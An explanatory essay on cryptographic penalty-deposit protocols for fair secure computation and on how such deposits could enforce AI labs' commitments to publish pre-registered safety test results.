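# Penalty deposits from secure computation as a way to enforce safety commitments among AI labs

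## What problem would a penalty deposit solve?

A penalty deposit is money that a party locks up before a joint procedure begins and loses to the other parties if it quits after getting what it wanted. Cryptographers designed it for people who want to compute something together over a network but do not trust each other. The position of AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, looks similar in some respects, because they make promises about safety testing, compete hard, and have few ways to hold each other to those promises. Nobody seems to have published a scheme that uses penalty deposits to enforce such promises, so applying the design to labs is an extrapolation. It also carries over assumptions that suit computers better than companies.

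### Two labs and one promise

Take two labs, A and B, each about to release a new model. Each has promised to run a safety test and publish the result before release. Keeping the promise is costly: it takes weeks, it tells the rival how capable the model is, and a bad result may force the lab to hold the model back. The rival's publication, on the other hand, is useful to have. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that publishing costs a lab 3 units and that the other lab's publication is worth 5 to it. Lab A's outcomes are then:

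| | B publishes | B withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A publishes** | 2 | −3 |
| **A withholds** | 5 | 0 |

A does better by withholding, whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both withhold and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would get if both published. Taking turns does not help. If A publishes first, B already has A's result when its turn comes, and publishing would only lower B's payoff by 3. A can foresee this, so A waits, and B waits for the same reason.

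This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the larger question of whether labs could slow down AI development. The article was prompted by "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories say slowing down is difficult because each company faces competitive pressure not to do so alone.

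In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training at a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor cited an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to alone.

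Labs have an obvious interest in saying that their competitors leave them no choice, and there are reasons to think they overstate the point. One comes from Amodei himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a lab can benefit from adopting a safety practice first. Job candidates choose the lab with the better practice and tell the labs they turned down why, and those labs become more interested in the practice. The same essay grants that commercial pressure toward the bottom is "very real". A good enough reputation would shrink the cost of 3 in the table, perhaps to nothing.

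Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, makes a different objection, which is that a lab can pause its capability research on its own terms and resume if nobody follows, so the loss from moving first is limited. That seems right for a pause. It applies less well to publishing a test result, because the lab cannot take back what its rival has read. Irving also doubts that conditional promises ("we will if they will") are as easy to get as their supporters think, since a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. If anything, that is a reason to tie a promise to an event that a machine can check.

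### Ignorance, impunity and going first

Three separate difficulties are mixed together in the example.

A may not know whether B complied, because B can say it ran the test and A cannot inspect B's computers to check. An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains promises that depend on rivals. For example, Anthropic promises to match its rivals' overall risk reduction if there is strong evidence that all the relevant rivals can make a strong case for safety. The same appendix acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether this condition holds. There are ways to get such information without a deposit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab, and presented them as the step that makes other promises verifiable. Anthropic took this step alone,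 but the essay leaves common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress to coordination across the industry.

Even if A knows that B broke its promise, A may have no way to penalize B. When AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A moral commitment changes the table above only by whatever reputation a lab loses when it breaks its promise.

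One lab also has to go first, and this can remain a problem even where punishment exists, if the punishment is slow or uncertain. Suppose A could sue B and might win damages in two years. A would still have to publish today and carry the risk in the meantime, and B might decide that the lead was worth the damages.

A deposit addresses both impunity and the problem of going first, because both labs hand over the money before either acts. Suppose each lab in the example deposits 4 units, which go to the other lab if the depositor withholds. If A withholds while B publishes, A now gets 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 2 it gets by publishing. If A publishes while B withholds, A gets −3 + 4 = 1, more than the 0 it gets if both withhold and the two forfeits cancel out. Publishing is now the better choice whatever B does, and A no longer minds going first. A deposit does not solve the problem of ignorance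 by itself, because whoever pays out the money must be able to tell publishing from withholding.

### The cryptographic tools

Cryptographers met the problem of going first in a purer form, with data in place of promises. Following their solution takes a small vocabulary.

A *hash function* is a program that turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. If A changes one comma in its test plan, the hash changes completely.

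A *sealed value* uses a hash to fix data without revealing it. (Cryptographers call this a commitment, which is easily confused with a safety commitment, a lab's promise about testing, disclosure or release.) The lab joins its data to a long random string and publishes the hash of the two together. To open the value, the lab releases the data and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash. A could seal its test result on Monday and open it on Friday, and B could check that it hadn't changed. Without the random string, B could hash the words "pass" and "fail" on Monday and see which one matched.

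A *digital signature* is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If an outside evaluator signs a report on A's model, A cannot change a figure in it without making the signature invalid. However, a valid signature does not show that the report was true when the evaluator signed it.

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their private inputs. For example, A and B could learn whose model scored higher on a hacking test without seeing each other's scores. A party *aborts* if it quits the protocol early, in particular after it learns the result but before the others do. A could do this by cutting the connection as soon as it sees the comparison. A protocol is *fair* if either all parties get the result or none does.

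A *ledger* is a shared record that holds deposits and pays them out according to set rules. It is usually a blockchain such as Bitcoin, where thousands of computers keep copies and no single participant can erase the record that A deposited ten coins. A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a ledger and controls money. For example, it could pay A's ten coins to B unless A opens its sealed value by noon on Friday. Penalty deposits need only a simple smart contract called claim-or-refund, which pays the receiver if they publish a specified secret in time and otherwise returns the money to the sender.

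### Why cryptography alone cannot make the exchange fair

Suppose A and B both seal their test results on Monday and promise to open them on Friday. Neither can then change its result to suit the other's. But one of them has to open first on Friday. If A does, B can read A's result and refuse to show its own, because the seal only stops B from lying about it.

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that a better protocol cannot fully solve the problem, even if the labs reveal their results a little at a time. Informally, as cryptographers now use the theorem, no protocol can guarantee fairness for every computation without an honest majority, because one party can learn something about the result before the others do and quit based on what it learned.

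Cleve's theorem concerns a simpler task, in which two computers exchange messages to agree on a random bit. At every point, each computer has a default, the bit it would output if the other stopped sending messages. Before the first message the two defaults are independent, so if both are evenly random they match half the time. For the protocol to achieve anything, they must match more often by the end, with probability 1/2 + ε. The agreement therefore has to increase at some point during the exchange, and because the computers send messages one at a time, one computer's default reflects the increase before the other's does.

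A cheater can use that gap by following the protocol honestly up to some round and then checking its own default. If the default is the bit it wants, it sends one more message and then quits. Otherwise it quits at once. For a protocol of *r* rounds, Cleve defined 4*r* + 1 cheaters, nearly all of this type, which differ in the round they choose, the party they play and the bit they favour. On average, they push the honest party's bit away from even odds by at least ε/(4*r* + 1), so at least one of them must push it that far. Stronger encryption is no defence, because the cheater doesn't break any encryption and only chooses when to stop running the honest program.

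The guaranteed effect can be small. With 100 rounds and parties that always agree when both are honest (ε = 1/2), it is about an eighth of a percentage point. Doubling the number of rounds only roughly halves it, whereas cryptographers normally want a cheater's advantage to fall much faster.

Cleve's result on coin flips also limits what can be computed fairly in general. Suppose a protocol could compute every function fairly. Two parties could each feed in a random bit and have the protocol return 0 if the bits were equal and 1 if they differed. Someone who quit before learning the answer would have no information on which to base that decision, and the other party could toss a coin of its own. This would be a perfectly fair coin flip, which Cleve ruled out. *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* (2022) therefore states that some functions have no fair protocol, though cryptographers have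 found completely fair protocols for certain restricted classes of functions.

The theorem extends to larger groups, because Cleve could divide any group into two halves and treat each half as one party. Protocols exist that keep the bias negligible if fewer than half the members cheat, but the impossibility applies once half of them do. In a group of six labs, three would have to cheat together to reach that threshold, while in a group of two, one is enough.

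### Why cryptographers turned to money

For almost three decades, the usual response was to weaken the goal. In gradual release, the parties reveal the result in small pieces, so a party that quits is never far ahead. Under partial fairness, a breach may succeed, but with a probability that the designers can set low. In the optimistic model, the parties pay a subscription to a trusted server, which restores fairness if someone quits.

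In *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (2014), Bentov and Kumaresan criticized all of these approaches for two reasons. The honest party has to do extra work, either exchanging more rounds of messages or going to the server, and the cheater "essentially gets away with cheating". The second problem is worse on a network where new pseudonyms are easy to create, since a cheater can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one.

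Their alternative, taken from earlier work, was to penalize the abort financially instead of trying to prevent it. If a party quits after learning the output but before delivering it, each honest party receives a sum fixed in advance. Honest parties may still never get the result, so the scheme compensates them but falls short of strict fairness. Quitting before the output is known carries no penalty in this model. Bentov and Kumaresan expected such schemes to be effective in practice only if the compensation was well chosen.

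Earlier compensation schemes needed either electronic cash that few people used or a central bank that everyone trusted completely. Bitcoin made it possible to lock money under a rule and have a network carry out the rule. In the time-locked deposit described in *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness*, each party publishes a transaction that locks up some money for a set time. A party can take its deposit back by showing evidence that it finished the protocol. If it aborts, the honest parties can collect the deposit. Bentov and Kumaresan note that a trusted bank, or even PayPal, could fill the same role as Bitcoin.

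The guarantee depends on three assumptions. *Known parties* means that the protocol starts with a fixed list of participants, each with a key and a deposit, and that the list includes everyone who could break the rules. A *reliable ledger* holds the money, keeps time and pays out by rule, and no participant can block it or reverse what it has done. *Bounded deviation* means that a cheater has only a few possible moves and that a program can recognise each one. Beaver's thesis, *Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), describes the ideal case, in which cryptography leaves even a dishonest majority with "the ability only to withdraw". A lab that wanted to escape a promise about testing would have other options, such as training its model specifically to pass the test or releasing the model under another name.

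## How does a penalty deposit make a joint computation fair?

The simplest penalty deposit backs a single sealed value. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues built one, which they called a *timed commitment*, in *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (2013). A party seals a value and locks up money, which it gets back only if it opens the value before a deadline. Otherwise the money goes to the party waiting for the value. If lab A backs its sealed test result with 100 units and a Friday deadline, lab B still cannot force A to open the result, but A loses the 100 units to B if it misses the deadline.

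This works for one promise by one party. An exchange needs two promises, so one party has to deposit money first. If A does, B can choose not to deposit. A must then open its value on Friday or pay B 100, while B risks nothing. The deposits have moved the problem from who opens first to who deposits first, so the labs need a way to make A's obligation depend on B's.

Joint computations add another difficulty. If A and B want to learn whose model scored higher on a hacking test, neither has the answer to seal in advance, and one of them may read it and leave before the other sees it. In a second paper, Andrychowicz and colleagues extended their deposits to any function of two parties' inputs, but this required changing Bitcoin's rules. Bentov and Kumaresan dealt with both difficulties using a more basic building block, which also works for more than two parties.

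### Claim-or-refund

In a *claim-or-refund* payment, the sender locks up an amount of money *x* with a condition φ and a deadline τ. The condition is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of data. Any data *w* that it accepts, written φ(*w*) = 1, is a *witness*. If the receiver publishes a witness by the deadline, the ledger pays *x* to the receiver. Otherwise, the ledger returns *x* to the sender.

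To claim the money, the receiver must typically publish data, called a witness, that opens a particular sealed value. The witness goes on the ledger, where everyone can read it, so the receiver cannot take the money and keep the witness secret. The sender cannot take the money back before the deadline. Bentov and Kumaresan needed only two transactions to do this on Bitcoin.

A claim-or-refund payment rewards another party for revealing a secret, whereas a timed commitment makes a party forfeit its own deposit if it doesn't reveal one. A single claim-or-refund payment therefore penalizes nobody. The penalty appears when the parties link several payments, so that one of them pays for a secret early on and can recover the money only by publishing a secret of its own.

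### Splitting the result

Before using the ledger, the two labs, P1 and P2, run an ordinary secure computation with no protection against aborts. It compares their scores, splits the answer into two random-looking shares, and gives each lab one share instead of the answer itself.

For example, suppose the answer is the string 1011. The computation picks a random string for P1, say 0110, and gives P2 the string 1101. Neither party can learn anything about the answer from its own string alone, but together they can recover 1011 by writing a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree.

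The computation also seals both shares and gives both labs the two sealed values. P1's secret T1 consists of its share and the random string that opens the matching sealed value, and P2's secret T2 is built the same way. A program can therefore check whether a published value is the real T1 or T2. Neither lab has to trust the other to seal the correct share, because the secure computation seals both.

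Cleve's theorem still applies to this stage, so P2 may receive its share and cut the connection before P1 gets anything. This does no harm, because P2's share is a random string on its own. The parties still have to swap T1 for T2, a smaller problem that Bentov and Kumaresan call *fair reconstruction*.

### Two labs and 100 units

Set the penalty *q* at 100 units. The swap then has four steps, with invented weekdays standing in for the deadlines.

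1. P1 offers P2 100 for T1 and T2 together. The offer expires on Friday.
2. Once P1's money is on the ledger, P2 offers P1 100 for T1 alone. This offer expires on Wednesday.
3. P1 publishes T1 and collects P2's 100.
4. P2 reads T1, combines it with T2 and learns the answer. It then publishes both secrets and collects P1's 100. P1 reads T2 and learns the answer too.

If both labs follow the steps, each pays 100 and receives 100. Either of them can also stop at any point, with these results:

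| Where the protocol stops | Who knows the answer | P1's balance | P2's balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 never makes its offer | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| P1 makes its offer, P2 makes none | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Both make offers, P1 never publishes T1 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| P1 publishes T1, P2 never publishes T2 | P2 only | +100 | −100 |
| Nobody stops | Both | 0 | 0 |

Only the fourth row is unfair in the cryptographic sense, and it is the only one in which money permanently changes hands. P2 bought T1 for 100 and could have earned the 100 back by selling both secrets to P1, but it quit instead. P1 gets its own 100 back after Friday, so it ends up without the answer but 100 better off.

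Lab P2 always learns the answer first, so only P2 can quit with the answer and leave lab P1 without it, while P1 can only stall.

The gap between the deadlines protects P2. If both offers expired on Friday at noon, P1 could publish T1 a few seconds before noon and collect 100, leaving P2 no time to make its own claim. P2 would know the answer but would have paid 100 for it, despite following every rule.

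P1 also needs protection, because P2's payment can be reversed until the ledger settles. Bentov, Kumaresan and Miller (2017) point out in *Instantaneous Decentralized Poker* that a dishonest P2 might manage to reverse its payment after P1 has claimed it, in which case P1 would have revealed T1 for nothing. The labs therefore have to wait after each offer until a reversal is no longer realistic, which takes roughly an hour on Bitcoin.

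### Why P1 asks for a secret it already has

It looks odd that P1 pays for T1, its own secret. In a more natural design, each lab would pay for the other's secret, so P1 would offer 100 for T2 and P2 would offer 100 for T1. This works if both offers reach the ledger. An honest lab can always sell its own secret, and if the other lab stays silent, the honest lab also gets its offer back and finishes 100 ahead.

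A problem arises if P2 waits for P1's offer and then makes none of its own. P2 publishes T2 and collects 100 from P1. P1 now holds both secrets and knows the answer, while P2 knows only its own share. But P1 followed the rules and still lost 100, a price it never agreed to pay for the answer.

A lab that cared more about 100 units than about the comparison would do this every time. The problem gets worse as the penalty grows, and a penalty has to be large to deter anyone. No careful lab would deposit first under these rules, so A and B are back where the timed commitment left them.

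Adding T1 to P1's condition prevents the attack. P2 cannot collect P1's money until P1 has published T1, and P1 publishes T1 only to collect money that P2 has already locked up. This makes P1's obligation depend on P2's deposit, which two separate timed commitments could not do.

### Three labs and the ladder

The obvious way to extend the scheme to three labs is a chain of offers, but Bentov and Kumaresan show that it lets two labs cheat the third. P1 offers P2 100 for all three secrets, P2 offers P3 100 for T1 and T3, and P3 offers P1 100 for T1. If P1 and P2 work together, P1 publishes T1 and collects from P3, and P3 then publishes T1 and T3 and collects from P2. P1 and P2 now have all three secrets between them and can get the answer, so P2 stops without publishing T2. P3 never sees T2 and gets no compensation, because it has paid 100 and received 100. P1 and P2 together also break even.

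Their solution uses four offers and one larger amount:

1. P1 offers P3 100 for T1, T2 and T3, with the last deadline.
2. P2 offers P3 100 on the same terms.
3. P3 offers P2 200 for T1 and T2, with the middle deadline.
4. P2 offers P1 100 for T1, with the earliest deadline.

The labs then make their claims in reverse order, starting with P1. Each lab's balance changes as follows:

| Claim | P1 | P2 | P3 |
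| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 publishes T1 and collects 100 from P2 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| P2 publishes T1 and T2 and collects 200 from P3 | +100 | +100 | −200 |
| P3 publishes all three and collects 100 each from P1 and P2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a lab stops, the balances freeze at the last completed row, because every unclaimed offer returns to its sender. Take a late abort by P3. After P2's claim, P3 has all three secrets and knows the answer, but P1 and P2 are still missing T3. If P3 now goes quiet, P1 and P2 recover the 100 that each had offered it. Both finish 100 ahead and P3 finishes 200 behind. (The paper's text names P1 and P3 as the compensated parties here, evidently a slip, since P3 is the one that quit.)

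P2 needs 200 from P3 because it paid 100 to P1 in the first claim and must end up with 100 in compensation. P3 is protected because it publishes T3 only after T1 and T2 are public, so P1 and P2 cannot get the answer while P3 is still waiting for a secret.

The pattern extends to any number of parties, *n*. Everyone except the last party first offers the last party *q* for the full set of secrets. Bentov and Kumaresan call these the *roof* deposits. The parties then make the *ladder* deposits. The last party offers (*n* − 1)*q* to the one before it, that one offers (*n* − 2)*q* to the next, and so on until P2 offers *q* to P1. Each party in the middle of the ladder collects *q* more from the party above than it pays to the party below, and this extra *q* matches its roof deposit. If the last party reveals the full set of secrets, it collects the roof deposits and everyone breaks even. If not,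 the roof deposits are refunded and everyone who has published a secret keeps the extra *q*.

Six labs would need ten claim-or-refund payments. With a penalty of 100, the last lab would lock up 500 and the first only 100. This imbalance matters when the labs decide how large the penalty should be.

Kumaresan, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan (2016), in *Improvements to Secure Computation with Penalties*, identify two properties that make the ladder safe. The first is *extensibility*, which means that when a party sees the witness for the payment it owes, it can add its own secret to obtain the witness for the payment due to it, so an honest party that has paid can always collect. The second is *unforgeability*, which means that nobody can produce a witness that includes an honest party's secret until that party publishes it. Cheating parties therefore cannot skip an honest party and settle among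 themselves higher up the ladder.

A party that has made a ladder deposit must keep watching the ledger even if the protocol seems to have collapsed. Suppose P3 has offered P2 its 200, and P2 then fails to make the offer to P1. If P1 and P2 are colluding, P1 can still pass T1 to P2 privately, and P2 can claim the 200. P3 can recover the money by adding T3 and collecting the two roof deposits, but only if it is still watching. The protocol treats a lab whose server is down at the wrong time the same way as a lab that cheats.

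### The formal guarantees

Cryptographers state guarantees like these by describing an imaginary referee that everyone trusts, called an *ideal functionality*. They then prove that cheaters can achieve no more against the real protocol than they could against the referee.

Bentov and Kumaresan's referee takes an input and a fixed deposit from each honest party, and always returns the deposit. The dishonest parties count as a single coordinated adversary. To see the result before the honest parties do, the adversary must first deposit a penalty *q* for each of them. Once it has seen the result, it can continue or abort. If it continues, everyone receives the result and the adversary gets its money back. If it aborts, each honest party receives *q*. With two honest parties and a penalty of 100, the adversary must therefore deposit 200 to see the result early.

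This gives two guarantees:

- An honest party never pays a penalty.
- If a party aborts after learning the result and the honest parties don't get it, each honest party receives *q*.

Both hold as long as at least one party is honest. If everyone colludes, there is nobody left to compensate. The proof covers the money as well as the data, so even an observer who sees where all the coins ended up cannot tell the real protocol from the referee, except with negligible probability.

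The proof also assumes that time runs in rounds shared by all the parties. It assumes that the set of dishonest parties is fixed from the start, so it does not cover an attacker who takes over an honest party during the computation. Finally, it assumes that money behaves like cash, meaning that each coin has one owner and whoever receives it can immediately confirm that it is valid. Bentov and Kumaresan deliberately left out cheques and financial contracts that need a bank or a court to validate them.

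The guarantees don't cover the truth of the inputs. The referee computes with whatever each party submits, so a comparison can meet the guarantees even if a lab enters a false score. The theorem also doesn't imply that parties will behave well. It specifies who gets paid after an abort, and a lab that values the head start at more than *q* for each honest rival can still abort and pay the penalty.

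### Why quitting early is free

In the two-lab protocol, a lab can quit without losing money until P1 publishes T1. *Constant-Round Linear-Broadcast Secure Computation with Penalties* (Nakai and Shinagawa, 2022) distinguishes this kind of abort from the harmful kind, which happens after the adversary has obtained the output.

A lab that drops out before anyone has the result pays no penalty, partly because the outcome is still fair, since nobody has gained an advantage that needs compensating. Also, a lab that drops out during the initial computation, or before making its offer, has no money on the ledger to take.

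In the ladder, a party can lose money even if nobody learns the answer. This can happen if P1 publishes T1 and collects its 100, and then P2 stops. P2 has lost 100, though T2 and T3 are still private and nobody may know the answer. P1 must keep the 100 regardless, because the ledger does not show whether P2 and P3 have shared their secrets with each other. If they have, they hold all three secrets and can compute the answer, while P1 cannot. An honest P3 would receive nothing, but it would also have revealed nothing and lost nothing. The formal definition allows for this, since the referee can pay some honest parties and end the run without giving anyone the result.

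P2 can quit without penalty before making its offer, but P1's 100 is then stuck until Friday. With large deposits and long deadlines, a lab could use this to tie up a rival's money at no cost to itself.

A more serious weakness arises when a lab already knows something relevant before the protocol starts. A lab that quits early can't base that decision on the joint result, which it hasn't seen, but it can base it on its own score. If P1's model did badly on the hacking test, P1 can guess how the comparison will turn out, withhold T1, and get its full 100 back. Penalty deposits punish a party for leaving after it learns the result, so they do little to deter a party that would prefer no result at all.

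Kumaresan and colleagues have a version that also penalizes earlier exits. They designed it for multi-stage computations, such as a hand of poker, where a player might leave after seeing the first cards. The parties begin with a warm-up round in which each publishes a meaningless secret and collects a payment for it. A cheat who aborts during the warm-up may still pay no penalty and may leave some parties uncompensated, but nobody has yet sent a real message. Once everyone has completed the warm-up and an honest party has sent a real message, any abort leads to compensation for all honest parties, even if the cheat has not seen the final outcome. This version requires a larger deposit, which grows with the number of stages.

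### What later protocols improved

Most of the later work made the construction cheaper. The number of steps in the original ladder grows with the group, since the ladder deposits and their claims have to happen one after another. For six labs that comes to about twelve steps, or half a day at an hour each. Kumaresan and Bentov (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Incentivize Correct Computations*, reduced the number of steps to a constant. They used a joint lock in which several parties deposit together and each gets its coins back only by revealing its own secret. However, the number of transactions then grew with the square of the group size. Nakai and Shinagawa managed a constant number of steps with far fewer transactions, but at the cost of a larger deposit. Their comparison, for *n* parties and a penalty of *q*, gives these growth rates:

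| Protocol | Steps | Transactions | Deposit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bentov and Kumaresan | *n* | *n*² is avoided; grows as *n* | *nq* |
| Kumaresan and Bentov | constant | *n*² | *nq* |
| Nakai and Shinagawa | constant | *n* | *n*²*q* |

Half a day of waiting and a few dozen transactions hardly matter to a handful of labs that spend weeks on a test. The deposit does matter, because the lab cannot use that money for anything else. The oldest protocol still does well on the deposit it requires. Nakai and Shinagawa's first version also paid honest parties different amounts, though always at least the agreed minimum, and they needed an extended form of claim-or-refund to make the payments equal.

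Kumaresan and colleagues also reduced the amount of data the ledger has to check. Their *compact ladder* encrypts the result and uses the ladder only to release the key. Transaction size then no longer depends on the size of the result, so exchanging a 200-page report would require transactions no larger than those for a single bit.

The same paper's *dual-mode* protocol gives a stronger guarantee when most of the group is honest. In the ordinary ladder, reconstruction needs every secret, so the last party can deny everyone the result even if the rest of the group is honest. In the dual-mode protocol, any *t* + 1 of the *n* shares are enough to reveal the result. With six labs and *t* = 4, five shares are enough, so if one lab quits, the other five can finish and nobody needs compensation. Four colluding labs would be one share short, and they could get it only by entering a procedure that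 penalizes them for leaving.

In general, the protocol gives true fairness against *s* cheats, where *s* is less than half the group, and fairness with penalties against *t* cheats, provided that *s* + *t* < *n*. An earlier impossibility result shows that no protocol can do better. The protocol also needs the warm-up round described above because, in the example with four colluding labs, the first honest lab to publish its share would give the cheats the answer, and in an ordinary ladder the other honest lab might not yet be entitled to anything.

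*Amortizing Secure Computation with Penalties* (Kumaresan and Bentov, 2016) lets a group make one set of deposits and then run many computations in sequence, going back to the ledger only if somebody aborts. The main danger is a replay, in which a cheating party answers a complaint about run 12 with its old messages from run 5. The protocol prevents this by tying each share to its run number with a signature that the parties reveal only in a dispute. Kumaresan and Bentov acknowledge that the deadline has to be late enough for all the planned runs, so if somebody aborts the first one, the honest parties' money stays locked until the deadline.

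Bentov, Kumaresan and Miller removed that drawback by replacing Bitcoin with a ledger whose smart contracts can keep track of what has happened so far. Each of the *n* parties deposits *q*(*n* − 1), enough to compensate all the others. If anyone fails to deposit, the rest get their money back, so nobody loses money by depositing first. For each run, the parties then sign the list of sealed shares and send each other the shares directly. If one party withholds its share, the others submit the signed list to the contract, which starts a countdown. Before it ends, the accused party can avoid the penalty by publishing the missing share or by showing that the group has since moved on to a later run.

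Six labs with a penalty of 100 would each lock up 500 for as long as they wanted to continue. The earlier reusable scheme needed deposits that grew with the square of the group size. The contract also avoids the unequal roles of P1 and P2, since everyone deposits the same amount at the same stage. With two labs, the contract amounts to a pair of timed commitments that take effect only when both deposits are in. Bentov and colleagues wrote a working version for Ethereum, a blockchain that supports such contracts.

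Like many early results in the field, these papers did not establish how the protocols behave in combination. Bentov and Kumaresan expected their security definition to hold when parties run several protocols side by side, but they did not prove it. In *Insured MPC*, Baum, David and Dowsley (2018) criticized the existing constructions as monolithic and mostly inefficient. At the Financial Cryptography conference in 2020, they presented a version with what they describe as the first modular construction with *universally composable* security, meaning that the guarantee holds whatever else the parties are running at the same time. Labs would need that property if they had several exchanges open at once with different rivals. All of these protocols still penalize only aborting. Other researchers combine deposits with *covert security*, which catches a wider range of cheating with some fixed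 probability.

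## How would the design translate into commitments to pre-registered safety tests?

The protocols described so far penalize a party that leaves after learning the result, so they can back a lab's safety commitment only if breaking it resembles leaving in this way. Breaking a promise to publish a test result by a set date comes close, but releasing a dangerous model after promising to hold it back does not. The scheme below is a new construction that applies penalty deposits to the promise to publish.

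### A scheme for three labs

Labs A, B and C each plan to release a model in May, and each promises to publish the result of the same hacking test beforehand. They agree on one outside evaluator, set the penalty at 100 units and write the rules into a smart contract. With invented dates, the scheme runs as follows:

1. By 1 March, the evaluator seals the test plan and each lab seals a fingerprint of its model.
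2. By 8 March, each lab deposits 200. If any deposit is missing, the contract refunds the others and the agreement lapses.
3. The evaluator tests the models and gives each lab a signed report on its own model. Each lab seals its report on the ledger by 19 April.
4. By noon on 26 April, the evaluator opens the plan and each lab opens its report.
5. The contract refunds every lab that opened a valid report. Any other lab forfeits its 200.

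The test plan is a file with the tasks, the model settings, the grading method, the reporting date and the pass threshold, such as completing at most 5 of 100 hacking tasks. The evaluator keeps the tasks secret, because a lab that knew them could train its model to fail them, but the labs agree on the rest of the plan. Once the plan is revealed, anyone can check that nobody changed the threshold after seeing a score.

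The fingerprint is a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the instructions and filters that the lab adds to them. If a lab retrains its model, the fingerprint changes and the old report no longer covers the model. A harmless bug fix has the same effect, so each lab has to freeze its model for about eight weeks or test it again.

The labs pay in advance because a smart contract cannot make anyone pay a fine later. *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2019) gives this reason in proposing deposits for people who contribute training data to a shared model. Each lab deposits 200 because it may owe 100 to each of the other two.

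Sealing the reports is useful even when the evaluator has signed them. A lab that had persuaded the evaluator to run the test twice might hold two signed reports. Without the seal, it could read its rivals' scores before choosing which report to show.

Unlike in the cryptographic original, a lab that misses the 19 April deadline loses its deposit even if nobody has seen the joint result yet. A lab therefore cannot avoid the penalty by withdrawing after it sees its own bad score. The drawback is that an honest lab whose test overruns also loses its deposit.

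The other change concerns where the money goes. If forfeits went only to the other labs, three labs that all withheld their reports would pay each other equal sums and lose nothing. The public would get no results, and it is not a party to the contract. In this version, each lab that publishes collects 100 from each lab that withholds, and whatever is left goes to an outside fund:

| Who withholds | A | B | C | Outside fund |
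| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +100 | +100 | −200 | 0 |
| B and C | +200 | −200 | −200 | +200 |
| All three | −200 | −200 | −200 | +600 |

A lab gets its deposit back even if its model fails the test, as long as it publishes the report. If failing cost money, every lab would have a reason to push for an easy test or pressure the evaluator.

The labs also have to be careful about what they open, since anyone can read the ledger. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot make all its safety information public, because some is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. A signed statement of the score, the plan and the fingerprint would be enough for the contract, so the evaluator could keep the details of successful attacks off the ledger.

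### Where the fit is best

Suppose A and B open their reports at ten o'clock on 26 April. A's model completed 3 tasks and B's completed 4. C's model completed 11, which only C and the evaluator know. C has now read both rivals' results and has two hours to decide whether to publish its own.

If C stays silent, it aborts in the technical sense, and A and B receive 100 each. Establishing this takes no judgement, because the contract only checks whether C's signed report, which serves as the witness, is on the ledger by noon. C also cannot substitute a better score.

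If C forfeits 200 units to hide a test result, customers and rivals can also infer that the result is probably bad, which makes withholding less attractive than it appears in the table. Withholding a share in the cryptographic protocol doesn't allow a similar inference, because the share is a random string.

| Protocol element | Counterpart among the labs | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | A lab's model and the signed report on it | Partial: the contract accepts any correctly signed report, true or false |
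| Result | The three reports together | Good: each lab holds one and wants the other two |
| Abort | Reading the other reports and withholding one's own | Exact |
| Deadline | The reporting date | Good, though a program cannot tell an honest overrun from stalling |
| Compensation | 100 units from a withholding lab to each lab that published | Partial: the money goes to rivals, while the public carries much of the risk |

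The first row is the weakest. Proving that the evaluator tested the right model, and tested it properly, is a separate problem that the deposit does nothing to solve.

### What happened in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged test results in roughly this way in summer 2025, when they ran what Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* calls "simultaneous alignment assessments" of each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the labs also published their findings simultaneously. The published accounts mention no deposits.

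A deposit would probably have made little difference, because the labs had little to lose. They tested models that were already on the market, so no release depended on the outcome. The tests did not include OpenAI's GPT-5 because it had not been released yet, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. The findings were also fairly mild. According to Techzine, none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, although GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to help with misuse such as drug synthesis. The exercise shows that rivals can coordinate a publication date, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with a bad result on an unreleased model.

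Unlike in the three-lab scheme, the labs also swapped roles. OpenAI held the report on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic held the report on OpenAI's. A lab has little reason to suppress bad findings about a competitor, and may be tempted to exaggerate them. To hide its own model's faults, it has to stop the competitor from testing.

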